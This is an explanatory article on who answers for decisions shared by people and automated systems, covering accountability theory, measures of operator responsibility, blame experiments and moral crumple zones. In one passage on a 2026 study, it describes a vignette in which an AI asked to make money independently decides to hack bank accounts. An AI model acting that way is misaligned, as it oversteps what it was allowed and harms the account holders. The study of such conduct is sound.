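# Accountability in Human-Machine Teams: Tracing Decisions Beyond the Operator

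## What accountability means when people and machines decide together

Accountability in human-machine teams concerns who must explain and justify a decision that a person and an automated system made together, and who may judge the explanation. The subject draws on public administration, philosophy, law and the engineering study of accidents.

In a hypothetical case from defence work, an automated system gives an analyst a recommendation, the analyst agrees with it, and something goes wrong. Superiors ask the analyst why, because the analyst approved the recommendation, but the analyst never saw the reasoning behind it and cannot explain it. *What factors may influence decision-making* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022) takes the case from a 2020 article by Warren and Hillas on trust in autonomous weapons. In any real office, other people would have shaped the outcome long before the analyst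 saw the recommendation. Engineers would have chosen the training data, officials would have bought the system, and a manager would have set how long an analyst could spend on each item.

### What operators do in a human-machine team

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system that share a task and the decisions in it. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the system at the time, such as a pilot, a safety driver or someone steering a ship from shore.

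Operators have different roles in decisions. Some make the decision themselves and give the commands while the system carries out automated tasks, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The defence analyst has a smaller role, approving or rejecting the output of a decision support system (a tool that raises alerts or offers recommendations). When the system acts by itself and the operator watches, ready to step in, engineers call this having a human on the loop.

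The roles can change during a job. The International Maritime Organisation, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of ship autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated functions to one whose operating system determines its own actions. A single vessel may move between levels of automation during a voyage. Anyone judging an operator therefore has to establish first which role the operator had at the moment that matters. Lynch and colleagues describe an awkward combination that designers should avoid, in which the system has the authority to act and the human has to answer when the action fails.

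### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The most useful definition of accountability comes from a study of government, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union officials and agencies answer to anyone in practice, and found the word too vague. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and defend its conduct. The forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office, may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

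The actor first tells the forum what he or she did, and explains any failures. The forum then questions the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and finally reaches a judgement. There has been some dispute over whether the definition should include the threat of a penalty. Bovens thinks it should include the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction", however, because in many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone but still secures redress, and because forums also approve and reward. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failing, after which parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

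By this test, the analyst is accountable as soon as a superior can demand an explanation and act on it, even if the superior later clears the analyst. Accountability is the obligation to answer, and the forum decides afterwards whether the analyst deserves blame.

The machine cannot be held accountable in the analyst's place. An engineer can print a log of everything it did, but no forum can oblige it to justify itself or make it bear a consequence. Bovens similarly argues that openness in public bodies gives a forum the information it needs but does not amount to accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine that information.

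### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility" is a looser word than "accountability", and people often use the two interchangeably. Bovens points out that French, German, Dutch and Japanese do not separate them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, distinguishes four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Each sense has its own conditions.

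| Kind of responsibility | What it means | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the outcome | The actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome |
| Role | The actor has tasks or duties that come with a position | The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties |
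| Legal liability | The actor must pay compensation or bear a penalty | For negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the scope of the duty. For most crimes: a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind |
| Moral | The outcome was the actor's own doing, and the actor may deserve blame for it | The actor was a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or standard |

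The causal test is deliberately broad. An actor passes by being one of the causes, even if others contributed more. In the analyst's case, the system's output, the analyst's approval and the purchase of the system would all pass.

The four kinds of responsibility can still fall mainly on four different parties. Suppose the system misclassified an image and so produced a wrong recommendation. The system is causally responsible, but it can bear little other responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that a machine can have tasks, but no duties, liability or moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. The analyst has a duty to check recommendations as part of the job. If a court finds the product defective, the manufacturer may have to pay. Moral blame may fall hardest on the official who put the system into service after hearing that analysts had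 no way to check its output.

In real cases, the kinds of responsibility are harder to separate because they depend on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither, so the manufacturer and the official in the example must also have helped cause the outcome. A companion paper from York, *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), allows an exception for vicarious liability, under which an employer, for instance, may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

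Whether the analyst deserves blame depends largely on whether the duty was fair. Nobody can verify a recommendation without access to its basis, and a speed target would conflict with the duty to check. An analyst who failed at an impossible task had the role but does not deserve blame for the failure. Porter and colleagues call deserving blame "moral accountability". This differs from accountability in Bovens's sense, because a blameless person may still have to answer to a forum.

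Porter and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is heading for a crewed vessel. The radio link fails before the operator can send a command, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Heavy rain and a crust of salt have degraded the camera images more than they would have if the cameras had been properly maintained. The collision-avoidance system cannot classify the other vessel in time to avoid a collision, and several of that vessel's crew die. Six parties had legal duties along this chain of events: the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the maker of the sensors and the company that built the collision-avoidance system.

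The operator's failure to send the command contributed to the deaths, but the operator had no control over the dead link and so bears no moral responsibility for that omission. The operator might still deserve blame for something else, such as not alerting the other crew when that was possible. The owner could probably have foreseen that badly maintained cameras raised the risk of a collision. Liability may not fall on whoever contributed most, because it also depends on what a claimant can prove. Tracing the software's failure to a particular company or person could be so complicated that a lawyer for the families would be tempted to sue over the cameras instead, where the claim is much easier to establish.

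Non-specialists do not always apply these distinctions. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI (2021)*, an experimental study of AI-assisted bail decisions, found that participants assigned tasks, authority, power and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both about equally. The York group argues that blaming a machine is a mistake, and that talk of handing moral duties to one can help people avoid their own. The experiment covers a single setting, but it suggests that some people would accept an official's attempt to blame the algorithm.

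### The problem of many hands

Even when the kinds of responsibility are clearly separated, a forum may not be able to tell which of many contributors should answer for a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

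Thompson rejected the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility holds the person at the top responsible, and collective responsibility holds the whole group responsible. In the analyst's case, the head of the agency may never have heard of the system, and blaming "the agency" does not establish what any individual in it did. Thompson argued instead for personal responsibility, which depends on whether an official helped to cause the outcome and did so voluntarily. Officials typically dispute the first criterion by claiming that the same thing would have happened anyway, and the second by pleading ignorance or orders. Thompson proposed working out when such excuses remove responsibility and when they only reduce it. Four decades later, the York group set conditions for moral responsibility that have much the same structure.

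Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 paper on accountability in a computerised society, and machine learning has since increased the number of people and organisations involved. Ryan and colleagues note that several organisations may have gathered the training data, and that the software may include open-source components and rented cloud services. They add that engineers often work from informal requirements such as "recognise road signs", which nobody can test in every condition. In 2022, Nissenbaum and three co-authors observed that developers can use the inevitability of bugs as an excuse. Ryan and colleagues reply that this excuse is weaker for safety-critical systems, because reducing bugs is standard practice there and developers should be able to show evidence that they did it.

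When a forum cannot tell who contributed what to a decision, blame may fall on the operator, whom Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, or on nobody, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Ryan and colleagues summarise Thompson's later organisational remedies, which are to give additional bodies the job of oversight and to assign conflicting responsibilities to different entities. Both have to be in place before anything goes wrong, and the York group maps roles during development for the same reason.

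A 1997 study by McCarthy, Healey, Wright and Harrison examined accountability in the workplace. According to Lynch and colleagues, its starting point was that failures in organisational processes often leave operators with conflicting goals. Designers of what the study calls high-consequence systems therefore need to understand how accountability, work practice and tools relate within the organisation. Operators also need enough control over the system before anyone can infer that they are accountable for it. An analyst would need to look at how staff actually handle recommendations on a busy day, what the screen displays and what managers reward, since a job description that reads "verify all outputs" is very little evidence of who is accountable. Lynch and colleagues add a difficulty that has grown since 1997. Where a person and a machine share the decision itself, even an accurate record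 of who had which task may not show who should answer for the result.

### What the research on human-machine teams contains

Lynch and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on human-machine decisions to find out what influences them and to draw up design recommendations for ships without crews. In October 2020 they ran four searches on Google Scholar, ResearchGate, Scopus and Web of Science, and in November they added a fifth on accountability. The five searches returned 932 results. The team screened these, excluding articles on the technical development of algorithms and those that dealt only with interface design, and kept 47 papers. They added 18 papers on how automation affects human decisions, for a total of 65.

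The reviewers drew seven themes from these: decision support systems, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks and roles, accountability, and situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. As a check, two raters coded text from 16 of the papers and agreed on 85 per cent of it.

Accountability is one of the less covered themes in the review. The reviewers labelled nine of the 65 papers with it, and their summaries describe discussions, frameworks and a taxonomy, but no experiments. They also collected only 30 search results on the topic, because they took just ten each from Google Scholar and ResearchGate.

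Much of this literature concerns people in the analyst's position. Several authors doubt that an operator who cannot explain a system can fairly answer for what it does. Benzmüller and Lomfeld propose that systems should give their users reasons. De Laat is less hopeful about openness because it may leak data or help people get round the algorithm, and even a fully disclosed algorithm may be impossible to follow. Lemieux and Dang suggest recording decisions and actions so that investigators can later establish who made which decision. Such a record would help a forum with its questions, though in the analyst's case it might show only that a human pressed "accept".

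Lynch and colleagues concluded that research on accountability must look beyond the operator and the machine, using systems-based methods that can include wider influences such as the organisation. Of the summaries of the nine papers, only the one for McCarthy and colleagues mentions the organisational context. The conclusion therefore rests more on gaps in the literature than on its findings, together with one worked case, the 2018 crash of a Watchkeeper military drone. Thales UK, a defence company, part-funded the review and employed three of its five authors, but a recommendation to look beyond the operator hardly favours manufacturers. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) followed up the recommendation by mapping who makes decisions in the wider system around autonomous ships.

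That wider system is sociotechnical, meaning that people, technology, organisations and rules produce the outcome together. Its parts can be grouped into three scales. The smallest is the operator and machine, where the analyst reads a recommendation on a screen. The middle scale is the organisation, which includes the managers who set workloads and training, the officials who buy equipment and the engineers at other firms who design it. The largest is regulators and government, who decide what tests equipment must pass before anyone may use it and how much money there is for inspection. Decisions at one scale often affect another. A ministry that cuts a training budget has no contact with the analyst, but the analyst's supervisor then has to put someone on shift who has never seen the system fail.

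## How much control operators have, and how much blame they receive

It is fair to hold an operator accountable for a decision only if they had some control over it. In many human-machine teams, the operator now supervises the work instead of doing it, and supervision gives less control than the job description suggests. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed ways to measure how much one person contributes to a shared outcome. Psychologists have measured how much blame people assign to that person, and the blame often does not match the contribution.

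### Why supervising a machine weakens control

Engineers who automate a process tend to leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that this gives the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly monitoring the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Stepping in takes manual skill to steady the process, and cognitive skill to find the fault and decide whether to shut down or recover.

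An operator who rarely does the work by hand loses the skills it requires. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the irony that the person's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. A supervisor without these skills would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover. Years of approving recommendations therefore prepare the defence analyst poorly for when the recommendations are wrong.

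Monitoring is also dull. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) reports that operators of dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically, described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded together and the displays gave no quick overview. Pilots have a similar problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that their skills decay when automation takes over.

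Even an alert operator needs time to take back control. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers of an automated car took between two and 26 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 55 metres in two seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. The drivers faced no emergency, and some may not have been in a hurry. A designer still has to set the length of the warning before knowing how quickly the driver will respond.

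A system can warn of its own failure only if it detects that failure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) examines cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises continuously and remains responsible for the driving. In the experiment, the automation failed silently, following a path that would hit a neighbouring vehicle. The study compared haptic shared control, in which the driver corrects the automation all the time, with traded control, in which the driver intervenes only when necessary, as in the position Bainbridge described. According to the study, partial automation can also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility, although the law still holds them accountable.

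Bad design makes supervision even harder. Calvert and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2014 that found uncrewed aircraft had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft. They trace most of the difference to poorly designed control systems and interfaces, which suggests that supervision is weak partly because of how people chose to design these systems.

### How much of the outcome comes from the person

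Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on the operator's causal responsibility. Suppose that an observer knows everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected. Whatever the observer still cannot predict about the team's action must come from the human. The human's share is that remaining uncertainty divided by the total uncertainty:

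Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the team finally carries out. The Y terms are the machine's sensor readings (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes/no outcome with equal odds has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The share is 0 when the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 when knowing them does not reduce uncertainty about it.

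Take the analyst again, and suppose that the system recommends "yes" for half of the items and "no" for the rest. The analyst follows the recommendation 95 per cent of the time and departs from it equally often in each direction. Half of the final decisions are then also "yes", so the total uncertainty is one bit. An observer who has seen the recommendation can predict the decision with 95 per cent confidence, and the uncertainty that remains is

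−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Dividing by one bit gives the analyst a share of 0.29. The same calculation for other analysts gives the following shares.

| How often the analyst follows the recommendation | Analyst's share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

An analyst who overrules the system on one item in twenty has less than a third of the influence over the results. Few managers would expect this when the job description gives the analyst the final decision.

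The number measures the analyst's influence, not diligence. An analyst who tosses a coin for every item has a share of 1. One who studies each item thoroughly and agrees with an excellent system 99 per cent of the time has a share of 0.08, the same as a colleague who presses "accept" without looking and hits the wrong key once in a hundred items. A forum would need other evidence to judge whether the analyst had done the job properly.

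Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, with an operator who makes the final decision on every engagement. The operator's share depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for other objects. If the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, a rational operator relies on the machine so heavily that the operator's share drops below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally able, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, since a poor recommendation adds little to the operator's own judgement.

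The operator's share rises again if the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently. An operator who fears hitting civilians far more than the designers did has a reason to distrust even an accurate machine. When the machine's d′ was three times the operator's, the operator's share was less than 10 per cent if both used similar thresholds for engaging, but between 40 and 50 per cent if the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten.

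These results assume an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and makes the best use of it. They also assume that the system's behaviour does not change over time, and they leave out how long decisions take. This last omission matters for one of the paper's more surprising findings, that an operator who must approve each engagement has the same share as one who must stop it. Real operators get tired, and if nobody is paying attention, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will.

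### Degrees of responsibility for a single accident

The information measure is an average over many decisions and was intended for comparing designs in advance, but a forum usually has a single accident to judge. For single events, *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's act became decisive.

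Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose a car has two safeguards, a driver and an automatic brake, either of which could stop it in time. Both fail, and the car hits someone. Either one could have prevented the accident by braking, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the two degrees add up to 2. If the vehicle were heavier and stopped in time only when both braked, neither could have prevented the accident alone. Each would have been decisive if one other thing had changed, namely that the other safeguard had worked, so each would have a degree of 1/2.

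The degrees therefore do not add up to a fixed total, so a forum could not use them to decide what percentage of the damages each party pays. Adding another safeguard of the same kind to the first car would leave the driver's degree at 1. This fits ordinary thinking about safety, in which a driver cannot escape blame by saying that the brake should have worked too.

Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which takes account of what the person knew. It is roughly the person's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations he or she thought possible. Suppose the driver looked away believing that the automatic brake had a 95 per cent chance of working. Looking away would then cause an accident in 5 per cent of those situations, so the degree of blame is 0.05. It would be higher for a driver who had heard that the brake was unreliable. The degree of blame therefore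 depends heavily on what the manufacturer told the driver, but the calculation does not cover the manufacturer's part in this.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the underlying theory of causation with the test from legal scholarship that Porter and colleagues use for causal responsibility. That test gives only a yes or no answer, while Chockler and Halpern's account allows for degrees of responsibility.

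Douer and Meyer object that such a measure applies in hindsight to one known set of actions, and that people and machines depend on each other in ways that a count of changes does not capture. Neither measure accounts for duties. A passenger who could have grabbed the wheel may have the same degree of responsibility as the driver, although only the driver was supposed to watch the road. The calculations for the car and the analyst also include only the person and the machine. The manager who set the analyst's speed target influenced how often the analyst overruled the system, but the formula attributes every such decision to the analyst. An investigator could add the manager to a model like Chockler and Halpern's, but only after working out that the manager mattered.

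### Whom people blame when a person and a machine share the work

The best-known experiments on blame concern cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of a 2020 journal article, reports three online studies with more than 2,500 American participants. They read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a main driver drove and a secondary driver monitored, ready to override. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they followed similar patterns.

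When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received most of the blame, whether human or machine. In the first study, a human who wrongly overrode the machine and hit the pedestrian received a blame score of 87, and a machine that wrongly overrode a human received 84.

The results changed when both drivers failed, the main driver by staying on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver by not intervening. The first study, with 786 participants, produced these average ratings.

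| Main driver | Secondary driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

In this study, a human and a machine that made the same mistake received quite different blame ratings. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both a degree of 1, since either could have saved the pedestrian. The table shows that the difference arose because the machine received 11 to 15 points less blame when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine. A human who monitored a machine received about as much blame as one who monitored another human.

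A second study confirmed the reduction. A fully autonomous car scored 76 for failing to swerve, compared with 60 when it had a human monitor and 49 when it was itself the monitor. Participants rated either the car or its manufacturer. They thought the two drivers equally competent, so judgements of competence did not explain the pattern. The third study used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one person or five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared. The finding may therefore not extend to accidents where it is unclear what counts as a mistake.

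Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might treat manufacturers too leniently when driver and car both fail, and that governments may need to set safety rules in advance. But their participants read short invented stories, while a jury hears days of evidence about what the manufacturer knew.

More recent work suggests that a machine partner can also increase the responsibility people assign to the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The story described a problem, such as discrimination against applicants, but did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. The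 difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to shift blame elsewhere.

This was probably because participants thought the AI had less autonomy. They appear to have reasoned that a machine works within limits that people set, and that the person could have questioned it. Neither how much of a mind they attributed to the AI nor any threat to their own self-worth explained the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four used variations on one workplace. Still, the effect was similar across different kinds and degrees of harm.

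Other studies point the other way. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* found that people blamed humans and machines about equally for bail decisions. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, reviews earlier work in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated. It also cites an experiment in which participants assigned more responsibility to manufacturers and the government after a crash by an autonomous vehicle than after one by a human driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 psychology paper, notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame humans for similar accidents.

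Some of this conflict comes from different comparisons. The studies that find more blame for the car mostly compare a crash by an autonomous car with one by a human driver, whereas Awad and colleagues, and Nyilasy and colleagues, asked about a human and a machine involved in the same failure. Another experiment, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), supports the idea that people blame whoever visibly did the wrong thing. When one party asked the other to make money and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts, participants blamed the hacker more, whether that was the person or the AI. The operator seems most exposed to blame when both human and machine have failed, or when nobody can tell which did.

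It is hard to establish whether people are judging control when they do this. In the ambulance survey, perceived controllability partly explained the lower blame for humans in more automated vehicles. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision vignette*, a 2026 experiment, explains the difficulty with such findings. Its stories described how much authority the human reviewer kept, so participants who later rated the reviewer's control were partly repeating what they had read.

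### What happens to doctors who disagree with an AI

Medicine gives a more precise test, because doctors can follow or reject a recommendation and patients may sue over the result. A team led by Michael Bernstein asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants thought the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software, gives the percentages. For a missed brain bleed, 72.9 per cent of mock jurors held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged it, and 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

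According to the same post, the first figure fell to 48.8 per cent when jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Jurors who do not know the error rate apparently treat an alarm as proof that a careful doctor would have seen the problem.

How a hospital organises the work also affects how much blame a radiologist receives. In a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed. About three-quarters of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent did when the radiologist had read it twice and made the same error. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

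Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) examined treatment decisions in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their final sample had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Every participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

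Doctors who rejected an AI recommendation for standard care were judged most harshly. Americans rated them 4.74, compared with 5.45 for doctors who accepted it. German physicians rated the two groups 5.31 and 6.03, respectively. When the AI recommended unusual care, the doctor's decision to accept or reject it made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives unusual care, so the low rating might have nothing to do with the AI. But among American participants who read about a doctor giving an unusual dose, the average rating of the decision was 5.16 when the AI had advised that dose and 4.74 when it had advised against it. German physicians made a similar distinction, while German laypeople did not. The AI's support in itself therefore raised ratings in two of the three groups, though by less than one point out of seven. All the average ratings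 were on the favourable side of the scale, and the data date from 2023 and 2024.

These findings give doctors a reason to agree with the machine. A radiologist who fears being blamed for disagreeing might follow the AI on 99 scans in 100 instead of 95. In the balanced example, that would cut the radiologist's share of the outcome from 0.29 to 0.08 and make him or her less useful as a check on the AI.

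### The moral crumple zone

An operator in this position can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, and it may arise by accident or by intention.

Elish traces the pattern in the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not reach the tank because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had no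 direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* announced in a front-page headline that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but "human error" in the headlines left out the errors of the plant's managers and designers. She points out that the managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters and had saved time and money on valve tests, while the designers had built a control room that hid the state of the reactor.

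Certification rules can have the same effect. Under the rules that Elish describes, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009, only the pilot can be counted as having failed under these rules. The rules depend on pilots making the kind of recovery that Bainbridge thought automation would make difficult.

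Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island could see that something was wrong, which made it easier to blame them for not dealing with it.

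She studied a few famous cases, mainly through American news coverage, so her work cannot establish how common the pattern is. The car experiments support part of her account, because the technology received less blame when a human was present, but the human did not receive more blame than a human partner would have. The loan experiments come closer to the full pattern, since the human's responsibility increased.

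Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could unfairly be held legally liable for errors they had limited control over. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine* said that if a doctor trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

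*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a 2023 paper on clinicians' moral responsibility, argues that a lawsuit harms a doctor professionally and personally even when the hospital, as employer, pays the damages, as it usually does. The paper also argues that a software company that bears no liability has little reason to make its product work better than profit requires. Professional regulators can remove bad doctors from practice, but the paper finds no comparable mechanism for the companies. The doctor could decline to use the software, but that option gives little control if the hospital has built its workflow around it.

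### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite concern in 2004. A system that keeps learning after deployment may behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, so it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the system does. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have identified it as a military target. The pilot could not have checked the drones' assessment, and the engineers may not have been able to foresee this particular error.

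Later writers divided the problem further. As Calvert and colleagues explain, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps:

- a culpability gap, in which no human is legitimately to blame for the outcome;
- a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other;
- a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision;
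- an active responsibility gap, in which designers and users are not sufficiently aware of their obligations or motivated to meet them.

For the analyst who cannot explain a recommendation, the difficulty is one of explanation before it is one of blame.

A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same accident, because Matthias's claim is about who deserves blame, while the experiments are about who receives it. People in the experiments readily blamed somebody. Even a passenger in a fully autonomous car, who had no part in the driving, scored 33 out of 100 in Awad and colleagues' second study. If the public condemns a pilot who did nothing wrong, the responsibility gap remains, because nobody deserves the blame the pilot received.

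However, many apparent gaps in responsibility may appear only because investigators did not look far enough. At Three Mile Island, managers knew about the filters and could have acted. Someone who examined only the control room might have concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, or might have blamed the operators because no better candidate was in view. Before accepting that a gap exists, a forum would have to establish that none of the people who designed, bought, tested or maintained the system were to blame.

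### Whether meaningful human control solves the problem

The most common remedy is to demand meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates on autonomous weapons and basically means that humans should ultimately remain in control of relevant decisions, and so morally responsible for them. A loose reading that requires only a human somewhere in the process is insufficient, as Douer and Meyer's hypothetical weapon shows. The weapon would have complied with American and British policy at the time, and its operator could veto every shot, yet the operator's share could be close to zero.

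In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two stricter conditions, which Calvert and colleagues apply to road traffic. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that they may face moral consequences for its behaviour. That person may be the driver, but may equally be a designer or someone in a control centre.

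The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what the conditions add. Faulty sensors fed a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand or even know was installed. The system failed the tracking condition because it acted on false readings against the crew's efforts to keep the aircraft safe. The pilots could not satisfy the tracing condition either, because they could not appreciate the capabilities of a system they did not know existed. An investigator would have to look at the manufacturer to find anyone who satisfied it. Applying the conditions therefore directs attention away from the nearest operator, which simply requiring a human in the loop does not do.

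They work less well as a standard that a regulator could enforce. Calvert and colleagues call meaningful human control a philosophy, not an operational theory of control, and the tracing condition does not specify how well the person must understand the system. A company might try to meet it by giving a safety driver a day's training and a form to sign, which would leave the driver as a moral crumple zone. That would misuse the proposal, because Calvert and colleagues insist that control must lie within normal human abilities. A driver who has two seconds to react to a silent failure would not have meaningful control, even after signing the form.

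Philosophers and engineers also disagree about what should count as control. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires the human to have some causal influence on the outcome. On the tracking and tracing view, a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody operates it directly. An automatic brake could meet this standard even if the driver's share in causing the outcome were zero, provided that it reliably responds to the driver's wish not to hit anyone and that its designers understand it and accept their role. That may justify allowing the brake on the road, but not blaming the driver when it fails.

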